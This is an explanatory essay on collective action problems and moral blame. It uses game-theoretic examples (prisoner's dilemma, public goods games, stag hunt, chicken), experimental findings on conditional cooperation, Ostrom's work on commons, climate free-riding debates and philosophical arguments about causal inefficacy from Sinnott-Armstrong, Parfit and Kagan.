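# Collective action problems and individual blame: when judging a person's choices helps and when it does not

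## What is a collective action problem, and what is it to blame someone for their part in one?

A collective action problem, also called a social dilemma, is a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating, or sees no point in cooperating, and everyone ends up worse off as a result. To cooperate is to do one's part in the outcome that is better for all, and to defect is to fail to do it. For example, each visitor to a park saves a little trouble by dropping a wrapper, but if most visitors do this, they all get a dirty park. Overfishing and air pollution have a similar structure on a larger scale. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he backs out, but that a thousand people can hardly manage it, because each will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The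 economist Mancur Olson made the subject central to social science with *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

When a group fails in this way, people often blame its members. Judging whether they are right requires a fairly exact account of the choice each member faced, which game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) can give. It also requires specifying what "blame" means, because the word covers several different things.

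### The prisoner's dilemma

The strictest kind of collective action problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation ran an experiment with a game of this form in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version in which police have arrested two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get only token sentences on a firearms charge.

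The robbers cooperate with each other by staying silent. The table ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with Tanya's ranking first in each pair.

| | Cinque stays silent (cooperates) | Cinque confesses (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya stays silent (cooperates)** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Tanya confesses (defects)** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Cinque stays silent, Tanya gets 4 by confessing and 3 by staying silent. If he confesses, she gets 2 by confessing and 1 by staying silent. Confessing is better for her whatever he does, so game theorists call it her dominant choice. She does not have to guess what he will do or even know what he wants. He is in the same position, so both confess and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had stayed silent. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*, reduces the dilemma to two features: defecting is dominant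 for each player, and the players do worse when all defect than when all cooperate.

Pettit argues that neither talking to each other nor being less selfish would be enough for the robbers to escape the dilemma. They could promise each other silence, but each would still do better by breaking the promise. A promise helps only if they mind breaking it, and in that case the numbers in the table were wrong to begin with, since they are supposed to include everything that matters to the players. To show that unselfishness is not enough, Pettit imagines two prisoners who care only about each other, and a prosecutor who changes the deal so that a confession shortens the *other* prisoner's sentence. Each confesses for the other's sake, and each gets an outcome he likes less than mutual silence. The dilemma arises because the players have different aims, and those aims may be generous.

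### Four people and a pot of tokens

Experimenters who study larger groups mostly use the public goods game, in which people keep tokens or put them into a pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used a version with conveniently simple numbers. Four people hold 20 tokens each, which they can exchange for money. Each decides, without knowing what the others are doing, how many to put into the pot. Every token in the pot then pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including anyone who put in nothing. CORE Econ, a publisher of open economics textbooks, offers the same game as a classroom exercise and explains where the 0.4 comes from: each token in the pot turns into 1.6 tokens, and a quarter of 1.6 is 0.4. A player's income in a round is therefore

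20 − (own contribution) + 0.4 × (total contribution of all four).

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6. The group as a whole gets 1.6, a gain of 0.6. Individual and group interests conflict in this way in any game of this type where a token returns less than 1 to the person who gives it and more than 1 to the group.

The choice is easiest to see if each player either contributes all 20 tokens or keeps them all.

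| How many of the other three contribute | Income from contributing | Income from keeping | Gain from keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| One | 16 | 28 | 12 |
| Two | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| All three | 32 | 44 | 12 |

Each player gets 32 tokens if all four contribute and 20 if none does. A lone defector gets 44, and a lone contributor gets 8. The last column never changes because a defector always keeps 20 tokens and forgoes the 8 they would have returned to her, a gain of 12. Each of the other three loses 8 tokens when she defects, 24 in total, whatever the others do. The game is therefore a four-person prisoner's dilemma.

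In the same table, two defectors in a group of four get 36 each, which is still more than the 32 they would have had if everyone had contributed. Defectors get less than that only when a third person defects. Contributors lose as soon as one person defects, but the 24 they then get is still more than the 20 everyone gets when nobody contributes. With two defectors, contributors get 16 and would have been better off if nobody had contributed.

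The game is also unusual in that everyone can calculate exactly how much a defector harms the others, whereas a single wrapper in a park or a single car on the road may do no harm that anybody could detect.

### Assurance and chicken

Some collective action problems are assurance games, also known as stag hunts, rather than prisoner's dilemmas. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help and the hare if not. Nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, so the players lack only assurance, meaning good reason to expect that enough others will cooperate. The token game becomes an assurance game if the pot pays out only when all four players contribute everything, and the tokens in it are otherwise lost. A player who contributes everything then gets 32 if the other three do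 the same and nothing if they don't, while a player who keeps the tokens gets 20 either way.

Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. Each therefore does best to defect, by driving straight, if the other cooperates by swerving, and to cooperate if the other defects. A household with a blocked drain is in much the same position, since everybody hopes someone else will fix it and everybody suffers if nobody does.

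The three games differ only in how a player ranks the same four outcomes, again from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Outcome for a player | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects while the other cooperates | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cooperates while the other defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The type of game affects what we can blame a defector for. In the prisoner's dilemma, she has taken an advantage that was available to her whatever the others did, whereas in the assurance game she may have wanted to cooperate and only doubted that the others would.

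### Four meanings of "to blame"

Suppose three players each put in their 20 tokens and the fourth keeps hers. The three get 24 each when they could have had 32, and one of them says the fourth player is to blame. This could mean at least four different things.

He might mean only that she *caused* the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) points out that, in this sense, a hurricane can be to blame for a ruined harbour and a cat for a broken vase. A software fault that deleted the fourth player's contribution would be to blame in the same way.

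He might mean that she *acted wrongly*. That is a further claim, because people often cause losses to others without wronging them. A poker player who wins a hand costs the other players money, but they have no grounds for complaint.

Or he might mean that she is *blameworthy*, that she deserves blame whether or not anyone blames her or any good would come of it. Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse*, distinguishes judging that an act is wrong from judging that the person is to blame for it, and notes that someone can act wrongly without being to blame. Philosophers disagree about what, besides having done wrong, makes a person blameworthy. Brink and Nelkin, in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, hold that a blameworthy person had a fair opportunity to avoid the wrong and did not take it. A fair opportunity requires an adequate grasp of moral reasons, the ability to act on them, and enough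 control over the situation.

Finally, the speaker might be *blaming* her. Blame in this sense is a critical attitude that the blamer holds towards someone for what they did. Philosophers disagree about what the attitude consists of. Some think a negative judgement is enough, and others insist on an emotion such as resentment. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example against the first view, in which a criminal knows that his partner's deed was wrong but admires him for the skill of it. Brink and Nelkin combine judgement and emotion, suggesting that to blame someone is to have an aversive attitude towards them that rests on believing them blameworthy. That belief can be false, so people sometimes blame the innocent. Many blameworthy people also escape blame because nobody knows or cares what they did.

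### Private and expressed, retrospective and prospective

A person can blame someone without expressing it. Brink and Nelkin mention blaming the dead, blaming from afar and blaming silently, and observe that people sometimes discover they have blamed their parents for years without realising it. Other philosophers, among them Michael McKenna and Miranda Fricker, treat blame spoken to the wrongdoer as the central case and silent blame as derived from it. The difference between private and expressed blame matters a good deal in practice. If a player only fumes at his screen, the defector's income and comfort do not change, and she learns nothing new about what he thinks.

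Retrospective blame is blame for a choice already made, while prospective blame is blame a person can expect if she makes a certain choice. Fehr and Gächter's participants played ten rounds in a row. Anger after round three could not bring back the tokens lost in it, but players may learn from that anger what to expect in round four. If a player expects the others' anger to be as bad for her as losing more than 12 tokens, she no longer gains by defecting, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. One outburst can therefore be retrospective blame for one choice and a source of prospective blame for the next.

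### Excuse and justification

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1957), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two ways a person can defend herself against blame. With a justification, she accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was wrong. With an excuse, she admits that it was wrong but denies that she was at fault, or fully at fault. In Austin's example, someone who dropped a tea-tray to head off an emotional storm offers a justification, while someone who dropped it because of a wasp offers an excuse. He thought that most excuses work only in part. A person who pleads clumsiness, for instance, escapes one charge by admitting to a lesser one.

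Coercion can justify an act or merely excuse it. In Sliwa's *The Power of Excuses*, a villain threatens to kill a child unless the parent praises his hideous sweater. The parent's lie is not wrong in the circumstances, so it needs no excuse. Sliwa contrasts this with a witness who gives in to police intimidation and testifies falsely, so that a court convicts an innocent person. The threats were serious, but less serious than years in prison for someone else. The witness therefore acted wrongly, though the intimidation may excuse her.

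In the token game, a player who keeps her 20 tokens because she needs the money for urgent medicine has at least a partial justification. A player has an excuse if she misread the instructions, through no carelessness, and thought that keeping tokens would help the group. If the medicine justifies keeping the tokens, the first player may keep them again in the next round, but the second no longer has an excuse once somebody explains the rules to her.

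The line between justification and excuse is less settled than these cases suggest. *Being Fully Excused* disputes the classical view that certain considerations are identifiably excuses and mark that line. Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, considers the idea that justifications contain excuses, so that a person has a justification only if there is an undefeated reason for the act and she would have had an excuse even without that reason. Some pleas common in collective action problems are similarly hard to place. "Someone else would have done it anyway" can mean that the act did no harm and so was not wrong, or that it was wrong but anyone would have given in.

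### Desert and effect

Whether the player who kept her tokens deserves blame depends on what she did, what she knew and what she could have done instead. Whether blaming her would do any good is a separate question, which depends on what effects the blame would have. Brink and Nelkin note that blaming someone who is blameworthy can be counterproductive, and hypocritical if the critic has done the same thing. *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism*, an online essay from Reducing Suffering, considers people whose genes and childhood have shaped them to act badly, and asks only about effect: "Would blaming the person be the best way to rectify the behavior?" Its answer is that in most cases it would not, because blame tends to make people feel worse and behave worse. Some philosophers would go further and say that blame is justified by its good effects, but they also need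 to know what those effects are.

Suppose the fourth player keeps her tokens in the last round of an anonymous game, knowing exactly how much the others lose as a result, and then goes home. She may well deserve blame, but the silent anger of three strangers will not change anything she does. Suppose instead that she kept her tokens in the first round because the instructions misled her. She does not deserve blame, but if the others shout at her, all four may contribute more in the second round.

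## How common are prisoner's dilemmas, and do collective failures show that people are bad?

A littered park or an emptied fishing ground does not by itself show that the people who used it were selfish, if the incentives would have led most people to the same result. Such incentives are easy to find.

### Why the structure recurs

A prisoner's dilemma usually arises when one person bears the cost of something that benefits many people. A factory owner who fits a filter pays the full cost, while everyone downwind breathes cleaner air, including rival owners who have not fitted one.

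Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that collective action gets harder as the group grows. In the four-person token game, each token in the pot turns into 1.6 tokens, of which the contributor gets back 0.4. If 40 people share the same 1.6 tokens, she gets back 0.04, so she loses 0.96 of each token she contributes instead of 0.6. Large groups are also harder to organise, and their members are less likely to notice one missing contribution. Olson made an exception for groups in which one member gets so much of the benefit that she would pay for it alone. Someone entitled to 70 per cent of the pot would get back 1.12 tokens for each one she put in, so she would contribute regardless of what the others did. Without such a member, he thought, a large group needs coercion or a reward that only contributors receive, such as the insurance that some unions offer.

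People who don't contribute to a common cause may still care about it. Olson pointed to American trade unions, where over 90 per cent of workers stayed away from meetings, yet over 90 per cent voted to make membership and dues compulsory for everyone, including themselves.

Group size alone may matter less than Olson supposed. Isaac, Walker and Williams, in *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1994), found that groups of 40 and 100 contributed at least as much as groups of 4 and 10 when a contributed token returned the same amount to each player regardless of group size. Large groups may discourage contributions mainly when each person's return shrinks as the group grows.

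Secrecy and competition make cooperation harder. Neighbours notice a household that misses the street clean-up, but nobody sees how much a skipper catches far out at sea. A skipper who limits his catch to protect the stock also earns less than his rivals, who can then outbid him for crew and boats. After some years, most of the remaining skippers may be ones who never held back, because those who did have gone out of business.

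### Commons that failed and commons that lasted

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known account of such a failure in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes herders sharing a pasture. Suppose there are 100 herders, and one more cow is worth 100 francs to its owner but does 200 francs of damage to the grazing, spread evenly over all of them. The owner gains 100 francs and loses 2, so he is 98 francs better off, while the village as a whole is 100 francs worse off. Every other herder has the same incentive to add a cow.

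Hardin did not blame the ruin of the pasture on wickedness, and he had little hope that appeals to conscience would prevent it. He argued that a herder who is asked to hold back for the common good takes the request to mean that others will condemn him openly if he refuses and secretly think him a fool if he agrees. Hardin proposed private property and coercion that people agree to impose on one another, as with taxes.

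The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many communities had found other ways out. In the Swiss village of Törbel, farmers have grazed common alpine meadows for centuries under a 1517 rule that nobody may send up more cows than he can feed through the winter. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers who had been fighting over the best spots began in the 1970s to draw lots for them each September and then move along one spot a day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. In Bodrum, also in Turkey, fishers never agreed on rules, and too many boats chased the same fish. Better character is an unlikely explanation for Alanya's success.

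The lasting arrangements Ostrom studied had several features in common. Everybody knew who could use the resource and where its boundaries lay. The rules suited local conditions and kept what each user contributed roughly in line with what they received, and most users had a say in changing them. The monitors were users themselves or answered to users. Penalties started small and grew with repeat offenses. People could settle disputes cheaply and nearby, and the government let them make their own rules. Large systems were built up from smaller ones.

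Ostrom deliberately sought out arrangements that had survived, so we cannot estimate from her cases what share of commons succeed. They do show that users left to themselves need not fail, and Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, reviewing 91 later studies in 2010, found good support for her conditions. Hardin conceded in 1998 that he should have written of the *unmanaged* commons. However, most of Ostrom's successes involved fairly small, stable groups whose members could watch each other, unlike the users of the atmosphere.

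### Why contributions fall

Laboratory groups start with no history or institutions. In public goods games, players usually begin by contributing 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens, according to John Ledyard's 1995 survey of the experiments. Contributions then fall over the rounds, and by the tenth most players give little or nothing.

One explanation for the fall in contributions is that the players are selfish and need a few rounds to learn that they earn more by keeping their tokens. James Andreoni tested this in *Why Free Ride?* (1988) by unexpectedly restarting the game after the last round. Contributions jumped back up, which is hard to explain if the players had simply learned that keeping tokens earned them more.

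*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) offers a better explanation by separating what players want to do from what they expect of others. Each player chose a contribution, then filled in a table stating how much he would give for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. The experimenters then picked one player in each group at random and used his table to set his contribution, based on the other three players' first choices. Since anyone might be picked, a careless answer could cost a player money. About a third of the players were free riders, who wrote zero in every row. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, though most of them stayed a little below the others' average.

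A mixture like this can produce the decline. Suppose three of four players give 20 tokens in the first round, and each then gives the average of what the other three players gave in the previous round, while the fourth player never gives anything. The three contribute 13.3 tokens each in the second round, 8.9 in the third and about half a token in the tenth. An observer who saw only the tenth round would see four people keeping nearly everything, and could not tell which of them had never meant to give. Contributions can fall even without a free rider. If all four players start at 20 tokens and then give 90 per cent of the others' average from the previous round, each gives less than 8 tokens by the tenth round.

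The basic finding has held up well. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and found that conditional cooperation was the predominant pattern, free riding was frequent, and people who gave a lot whatever the others did were very rare. Herrmann and Thöni's 2009 replication in Russia found a similar share of conditional cooperators to the original Swiss study but a different mix of other types, according to *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. Estimates also depend on how strictly researchers define a conditional cooperator. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) classified 38.8 per cent of participants as matching the others' average contribution almost token for token.

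Conditional cooperators' motives are less clear. About half the players show the same pattern when they play against computers and nobody else can benefit from their tokens, so some of them may have misunderstood the game. But Baader, Gächter and colleagues found signs of real concern for others. In their experiments, people were more likely to return a first player's cooperation when defecting would gain them less and would hurt the first player more. In a second study, participants played 64 different games, and most placed a positive weight on other people's payoffs. The researchers concluded that conditional cooperation is not a fixed trait, since the same person may cooperate or defect depending on the payoffs.

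If unconditional cooperators are as rare as this, a group's success is not good evidence that its members are exceptionally virtuous either. Gächter (2007) predicted that conditional cooperators can keep contributions high when they know they are grouped with other conditional cooperators, and that the same people will shirk when others in their group do.

### Conflict in daily life

People seem to meet fewer conflicts of interest in daily life than the literature on prisoner's dilemmas might suggest. In *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life*, Columbus, Molho and colleagues (2020) messaged Dutch volunteers seven times a day for a week to ask about their latest situation with someone else. In the first study, 139 couples reported on situations with their partners, and in the second, 284 people reported on situations with anybody they had met. Participants in both studies rated the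 conflict between their own interests and the other person's on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating was above the midpoint in only 7.25 per cent of situations in the first study and 9.45 per cent in the second. Participants in the second study described their own behaviour as uncooperative about 5 per cent of the time, and other people's about 7 per cent.

The second group also played four anonymous games for money, once each, and rated the conflict in each before learning the result.

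| Game | Share who cooperated | Average rating of conflict (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 56.1% | 3.23 |
| Chicken | 78.9% | 3.20 |
| Stag hunt (assurance game) | 81.8% | 2.25 |
| Maximising difference | 89.3% | 2.12 |

In the last game, the players' interests coincide almost completely. The situation people reported most often in daily life had ratings much like those of the stag hunt. Even dealings with strangers were mostly harmless, and Van Lange and Columbus (2021) remark that the people involved would rarely have had a selfish motive to hurt each other. More than half the participants cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma with a stranger they would never identify, even though they gave something up by doing so.

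These figures do not show that real prisoner's dilemmas make up less than a tenth of social life because, as Columbus and colleagues warn, ratings cannot reveal the actual structure of a situation. Someone who cares about her husband, or expects to need his help next week, may see no conflict where a stranger would see a lot. The conflict people perceive also does not always match the payoffs. On a standard measure, the players' payoffs in chicken are as well aligned as in the stag hunt, but participants thought chicken involved nearly as much conflict as the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because another player could exploit them.

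The method also misses most large collective action problems. A participant who drove to work alone had no encounter to report, though he added to traffic and pollution. People may therefore be right that their dealings with each other are mostly friendly, and still contribute every day to collective harms to people they never meet.

### When better motives make things worse

The economist Kaushik Basu has constructed a case in which a group does more harm *because* its members have become more moral. In *The Samaritan's Curse* (Basu 2020), two rich players each choose A, B or C, and their choices also determine what a poor bystander gets. Each cell below gives the dollars that go to the first player, the second player and the bystander, in that order.

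| | Second player: A | Second player: B | Second player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player: A** | 102, 102, 20 | 80, 120, 4 | 108, 108, 0 |
| **First player: B** | 120, 80, 4 | 104, 104, 6 | 80, 102, 10 |
| **First player: C** | 108, 108, 0 | 102, 80, 10 | 106, 106, 4 |

If the players care only about their own money, they both end up choosing B, and the bystander gets 6. A player who then switches alone to A gets 80 instead of 104, and one who switches alone to C gets 102. No other pair of choices is stable, because at least one player could gain by switching.

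A good Samaritan now persuades both players to value each of the bystander's dollars as much as one of their own. When both choose B, each values the outcome at 104 + 6 = 110. A player who switches to C alone values the new outcome at 102 + 10 = 112, so she switches. The other player now values the outcome at 80 + 10 = 90 and can raise this to 110 by switching to C as well. Neither can then do better by switching alone, so both stay at C. The bystander's income has fallen from 6 to 4, and the two rich players now have 106 each, 2 more than when they were selfish.

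An obvious objection is that the players are only partly moral, since each cares about the bystander but not about the other player. Basu agrees that the trap would not arise in this form if everyone wanted the same thing, such as the largest total income. If both players chose A, the total would be 224, the highest in the table, and neither would want to switch. But if both start with B, the total is 214, and a player who switched alone would reduce it to 204 by choosing A or 192 by choosing C. Even two perfectly impartial people could therefore stay at B, each waiting for the other to switch.

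Basu invented this game to show that good motives can produce a bad result, but leaves open how often real life resembles it. A bad result alone therefore does not prove that anybody's motives were bad. It may still be some evidence of bad motives, if selfish groups fail more often than decent ones. The strength of that evidence depends on how often decent groups fail, and the decline of contributions in the token game suggests that this is not rare.

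Basu goes further and denies that people act immorally when they help to ruin a commons that none of them can affect alone. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees disagree. But Basu thinks a law can make such acts wrong. In his example, 100 villagers throw their rubbish into two ponds, and the fish in a pond die if two or more people dump there. Half the village uses each pond, so neither has fish, and no villager can change that alone. A law that closes one pond to dumping brings its fish back, and Basu expects people to come to regard dumping there as immoral, as most now regard tax evasion. He also suggests that society might declare people morally responsible before they are, so that the declaration comes true, and admits that there is a small ethical problem with saying so.

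### Is climate change a prisoner's dilemma?

Climate change is the usual example of a prisoner's dilemma on a global scale. Keohane (2016) sets out the standard view that every country benefits from a safe climate whether or not it pays for one, so each has an incentive to leave the cost to the others.

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that the main obstacle to climate policy is distributive conflict, a fight over who wins and who loses, rather than free riding. If free riding were the main obstacle, they argued, governments would make their climate policies depend on what other governments did, and would do little without a treaty to restrain free riders. They found neither pattern in the record. Much of the conflict they describe takes place within countries. Owners of coal mines stand to lose from a climate policy that makers of solar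 panels would welcome, and in their view a government's policy depends on which side is stronger.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action imply neither pattern, so the absence of these patterns is not evidence for or against free riding. The token game supports them on both patterns. A player gains 12 tokens by keeping hers whatever the others do, so a purely selfish player has no reason to respond to their choices. And Olson's member with 70 per cent of the pot contributes without any agreement, just as a country may close its coal plants to clean its own air. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, stood by their position. Their title makes a fair point, because if free riding is compatible with almost any pattern of policy, the patterns do not support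 it either.

Later evidence counts against at least a simple version of the free-riding story, in which countries relax when others do more. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, examined climate laws in nearly 200 countries from 1990 to 2024 and found that a country tended to pass more of them the year after other countries had passed more. Among 40 countries whose environmental policies were scored for strictness, a one-point rise in the other countries' average score went with a rise of about 0.9 points in a country's own score. Melnick suggests that governments learn from each other whether green policies are worthwhile. He treats these results as correlations rather than proof of cause, and his model allows for some countries to free-ride while others follow the leaders.

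Individuals may respond to each other too. Carattini et al. (2017) surveyed the evidence on voluntary climate action and concluded that some people will cooperate if others do, even in a global dilemma, and that local norms play a central role where people can see them. Promises seem to be a weak substitute for seeing others act. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger report experiments in ten major emitting countries that tested whether one government's pledge raised support for ambitious policy abroad. Unconditional pledges did, but pledges to act if others acted did not.

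### What the diagnosis changes about blame

Suppose a lake has almost no fish left, and one of the people who fished there took far more than the stock could sustain. If the people fishing there faced a prisoner's dilemma, her neighbours have a legitimate complaint against her, though she may have an excuse.

If the fishery was an assurance problem, and the fisher overfished only because she expected the others to, her critics would have to show that this expectation was unreasonable or that she could easily have found out she was wrong. If she had watched her neighbours overfish for years, it is hard to say what else she should have believed. Someone who could have called a meeting or published the catches, but did not bother, may be more at fault than she is.

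In a conflict over who bears the burden, everyone may agree that the catch must fall, but owners of large boats want equal cuts for all, while owners of small boats say equal cuts would ruin them. Calling them all free riders misses their disagreement over how to divide the cuts. A small-boat owner who holds out for a fairer share may have a good case, but a large-boat owner who bribes the inspector plainly does not. Seeing climate politics as this kind of conflict shifts attention from ordinary drivers to the people who have the power to block a policy, and to how they use it.

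The lake is empty in all three cases, so one has to look at what people do when circumstances change to tell the cases apart. Someone who lacked only assurance should cut her catch once she has proof that the others have cut theirs, and someone who objected to the terms may do so if she is compensated. If a fisher has received both proof and compensation and still takes as much as before, that is much better evidence about her character than the empty lake was.

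## If one person's choice makes no difference, is there anything to blame them for?

In the token game, a player who keeps her 20 tokens leaves the other three with 24 fewer tokens between them, so they have a definite loss to complain about. In larger collective action problems, there may be no such loss. It is hard to believe that any flood will be smaller because one driver leaves the car at home on a Sunday, and farms will probably raise just as many chickens if one shopper doesn't buy one. Philosophers call it causal inefficacy when one person's choice makes no difference to the collective outcome. If individual choices in these problems do make no difference, a person who defects seems to have harmed nobody, and it is unclear what anyone could blame her for.

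### The Sunday drive

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, gave the argument its best-known form. He imagines driving a petrol-hungry sport utility vehicle on a fine Sunday afternoon, purely for fun, and asks whether he has a moral obligation not to. He does not doubt that global warming is a grave problem or that governments ought to tackle it. College of Charleston's *It’s Not My Fault*, a teaching outline of the paper, sets out his steps and adds objections to them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

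1. Governments' duty to fix a problem does not pass to each citizen when they neglect it. If a government leaves a bridge unsafe, no citizen has to go and fill in one of the cracks.
2. Global warming will happen whether or not he takes the drive, and the drive alone would not bring it about. The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm.
3. An act that is neither necessary nor sufficient for a harm counts as a cause of it only if something singles the act out, such as an intention to do harm or the fact that the act is unusual.
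4. Driving for fun is common, and the driver intends no harm, so the drive harms nobody.
5. No other moral principle forbids the drive.
6. He therefore has no moral obligation to stay at home.

The third step deals with an awkward case. Three people are enough to push a car over a cliff with someone inside it. Five are already pushing when a sixth joins in. The car would have gone over without him, yet he plainly harms the passenger. Sinnott-Armstrong agrees, citing the man's intention and how unusual the act is. He thinks the Sunday driver is more like someone who pours a quart of water into a flooding river because she is tired of carrying it.

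One example in the outline is a man who joins the pushers for the exercise, knowing that the passenger will die. He does not intend the death, but he seems responsible for it. Another example is slave owning, which was once quite common. Sinnott-Armstrong answers that owning a slave is sufficient to harm someone, however many others do it. That answer does not help with the man who wants exercise, because his push is neither necessary nor sufficient for the death. The fact that pushing cars off cliffs is unusual is a weak basis for distinguishing him from the driver.

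For the fifth step, Sinnott-Armstrong gives a counterexample to each of the principles that people usually appeal to. Some say that we must not join a group whose acts together cause harm. He imagines an airport where everybody talks so loudly that some passengers miss their flights, and thinks that one more person may talk loudly if the rest will anyway. Others ask what would happen if everyone did the same. He replies that it would be a disaster if nobody had children, but a person who decides not to have them does nothing wrong.

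He rules out only the accusation that a wasteful driver has violated an obligation. He allows that we might be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving in general, that people who do it regularly should perhaps feel guilty and ashamed, and that parents might bring up their children to feel the same. The outline raises the question of how someone could properly feel guilty without having failed to do something she ought to have done. One answer is that the guilt is useful, though not deserved.

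Sinnott-Armstrong thinks individuals do have an obligation to get their governments to act. But one letter or vote seems as powerless as one drive. Julia Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, says the same of signing a petition or going to a protest. Anyone who excuses the driver because one drive makes no difference therefore needs a further argument for not excusing the citizen who doesn't vote.

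Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What’s Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, defend a more careful version. They call the Sunday drive "joyguzzling", and claim only that morality does not *require* people to stop emitting reasonable amounts of greenhouse gases for fun. They stress that staying at home may well be "optimal or virtuous" (quoted in Improbable Research's *‘JoyGuzzling’*, 2018). This version is stronger because it does not depend on a disputed theory of which contributions count as causes. The paper argues against the objections that joyguzzling shows a vice, contributes to harm, has negative expected value or exceeds the driver's fair share. Its main point on harm is that nobody has shown an adequate link between one act of emitting and any particular storm or drought.

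A critic of the argument could say, without appealing to harm, that the driver sets a bad example or lacks virtue. Skjerve and Lavik (2019), who also criticize the argument, do not find this reply appealing, because we want people to pollute less so that global warming does less damage. If they are right, the most satisfying reply would show that the drive causes, or might cause, some of that damage.

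### Tiny harms, widely shared

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover used a story about beans to attack the excuse that one person's act makes no difference. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes a different villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the plates end up just as empty as before, and each bandit still goes home with 100 beans. It would be absurd to say the second raid harmed nobody.

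In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit built on Glover's work. In one of his cases, 10,000 people lie in the desert in terrible thirst, and another 10,000 people each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart. The driver will share the water equally among the thirsty, so each pint gives each of them an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop. Nobody can feel the difference one drop makes, but if nobody pours, the thirsty get nothing to drink. In another case, a thousand torturers each turn a dial that raises the current in a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, and together they cause agony.

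Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Sinnott-Armstrong would say that this assumes what it needs to prove, since talking loudly at an airport also belongs to such a set.

Another reply is that each act in these cases does make a difference. According to the philosophy blog Philosophy, et cetera (2013), it is always a mistake to describe such acts as making no difference. Either many of them do a very small amount of harm each, or a few of them trigger a large harm. Brian Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, supports this with an argument about the torturers' dial. If each setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. But the first is painless and the last is agony, so at least one turn must make the pain worse, even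 if the victim can't tell which.

Hedden argues that a slightly stronger pain is worse even if nobody can tell it from a weaker one, against the natural objection that such a difference doesn't matter. He says that being unable to tell two pains apart is a fact about the victim's knowledge, not about the pain. He asks us to imagine an animal that feels pain but cannot make judgements about it. It cannot tell any two of its pains apart, yet agony is obviously worse for it than a mild ache.

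This seems right about pain and thirst, where only the intensity of the suffering varies. So a pint poured into the cart does, on average, about as much good as a pint handed to one thirsty man. Sinnott-Armstrong could accept most of this. He denies that his Sunday drive is like taking a drop of water from each of a thousand men dying of thirst to fill a squirt gun. Climate change gets worse, he argues, only if more people or animals suffer, and he thinks no one suffers more because of his drive.

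### A small chance of a large harm

If most single acts do nothing and a few trigger something large, each person who acts risks harming others. Shelly Kagan (2011) applies this reasoning to buying a factory-farmed chicken. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 1,000, so that 999 of every 1,000 purchases change nothing and the remaining one causes the farm to raise another 1,000 birds. A shopper who doesn't know where she falls in the count has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing those 1,000 birds to be raised. The expected harm is the same as if every purchase led to one more chicken. The size of the batch does not matter, because a larger batch lowers the chance and raises the harm by the same factor.

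Alastair Norcross made a similar calculation in 2004. He assumed that people eat 25 chickens a year and that the industry cuts production only when 10,000 of them stop eating chicken. One person who stops then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year. On average, she spares 25 birds a year, the number she would have eaten.

If Kagan is right, we can blame the shopper for the risk she took even if her purchase turns out to have done nothing, just as we blame a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone.

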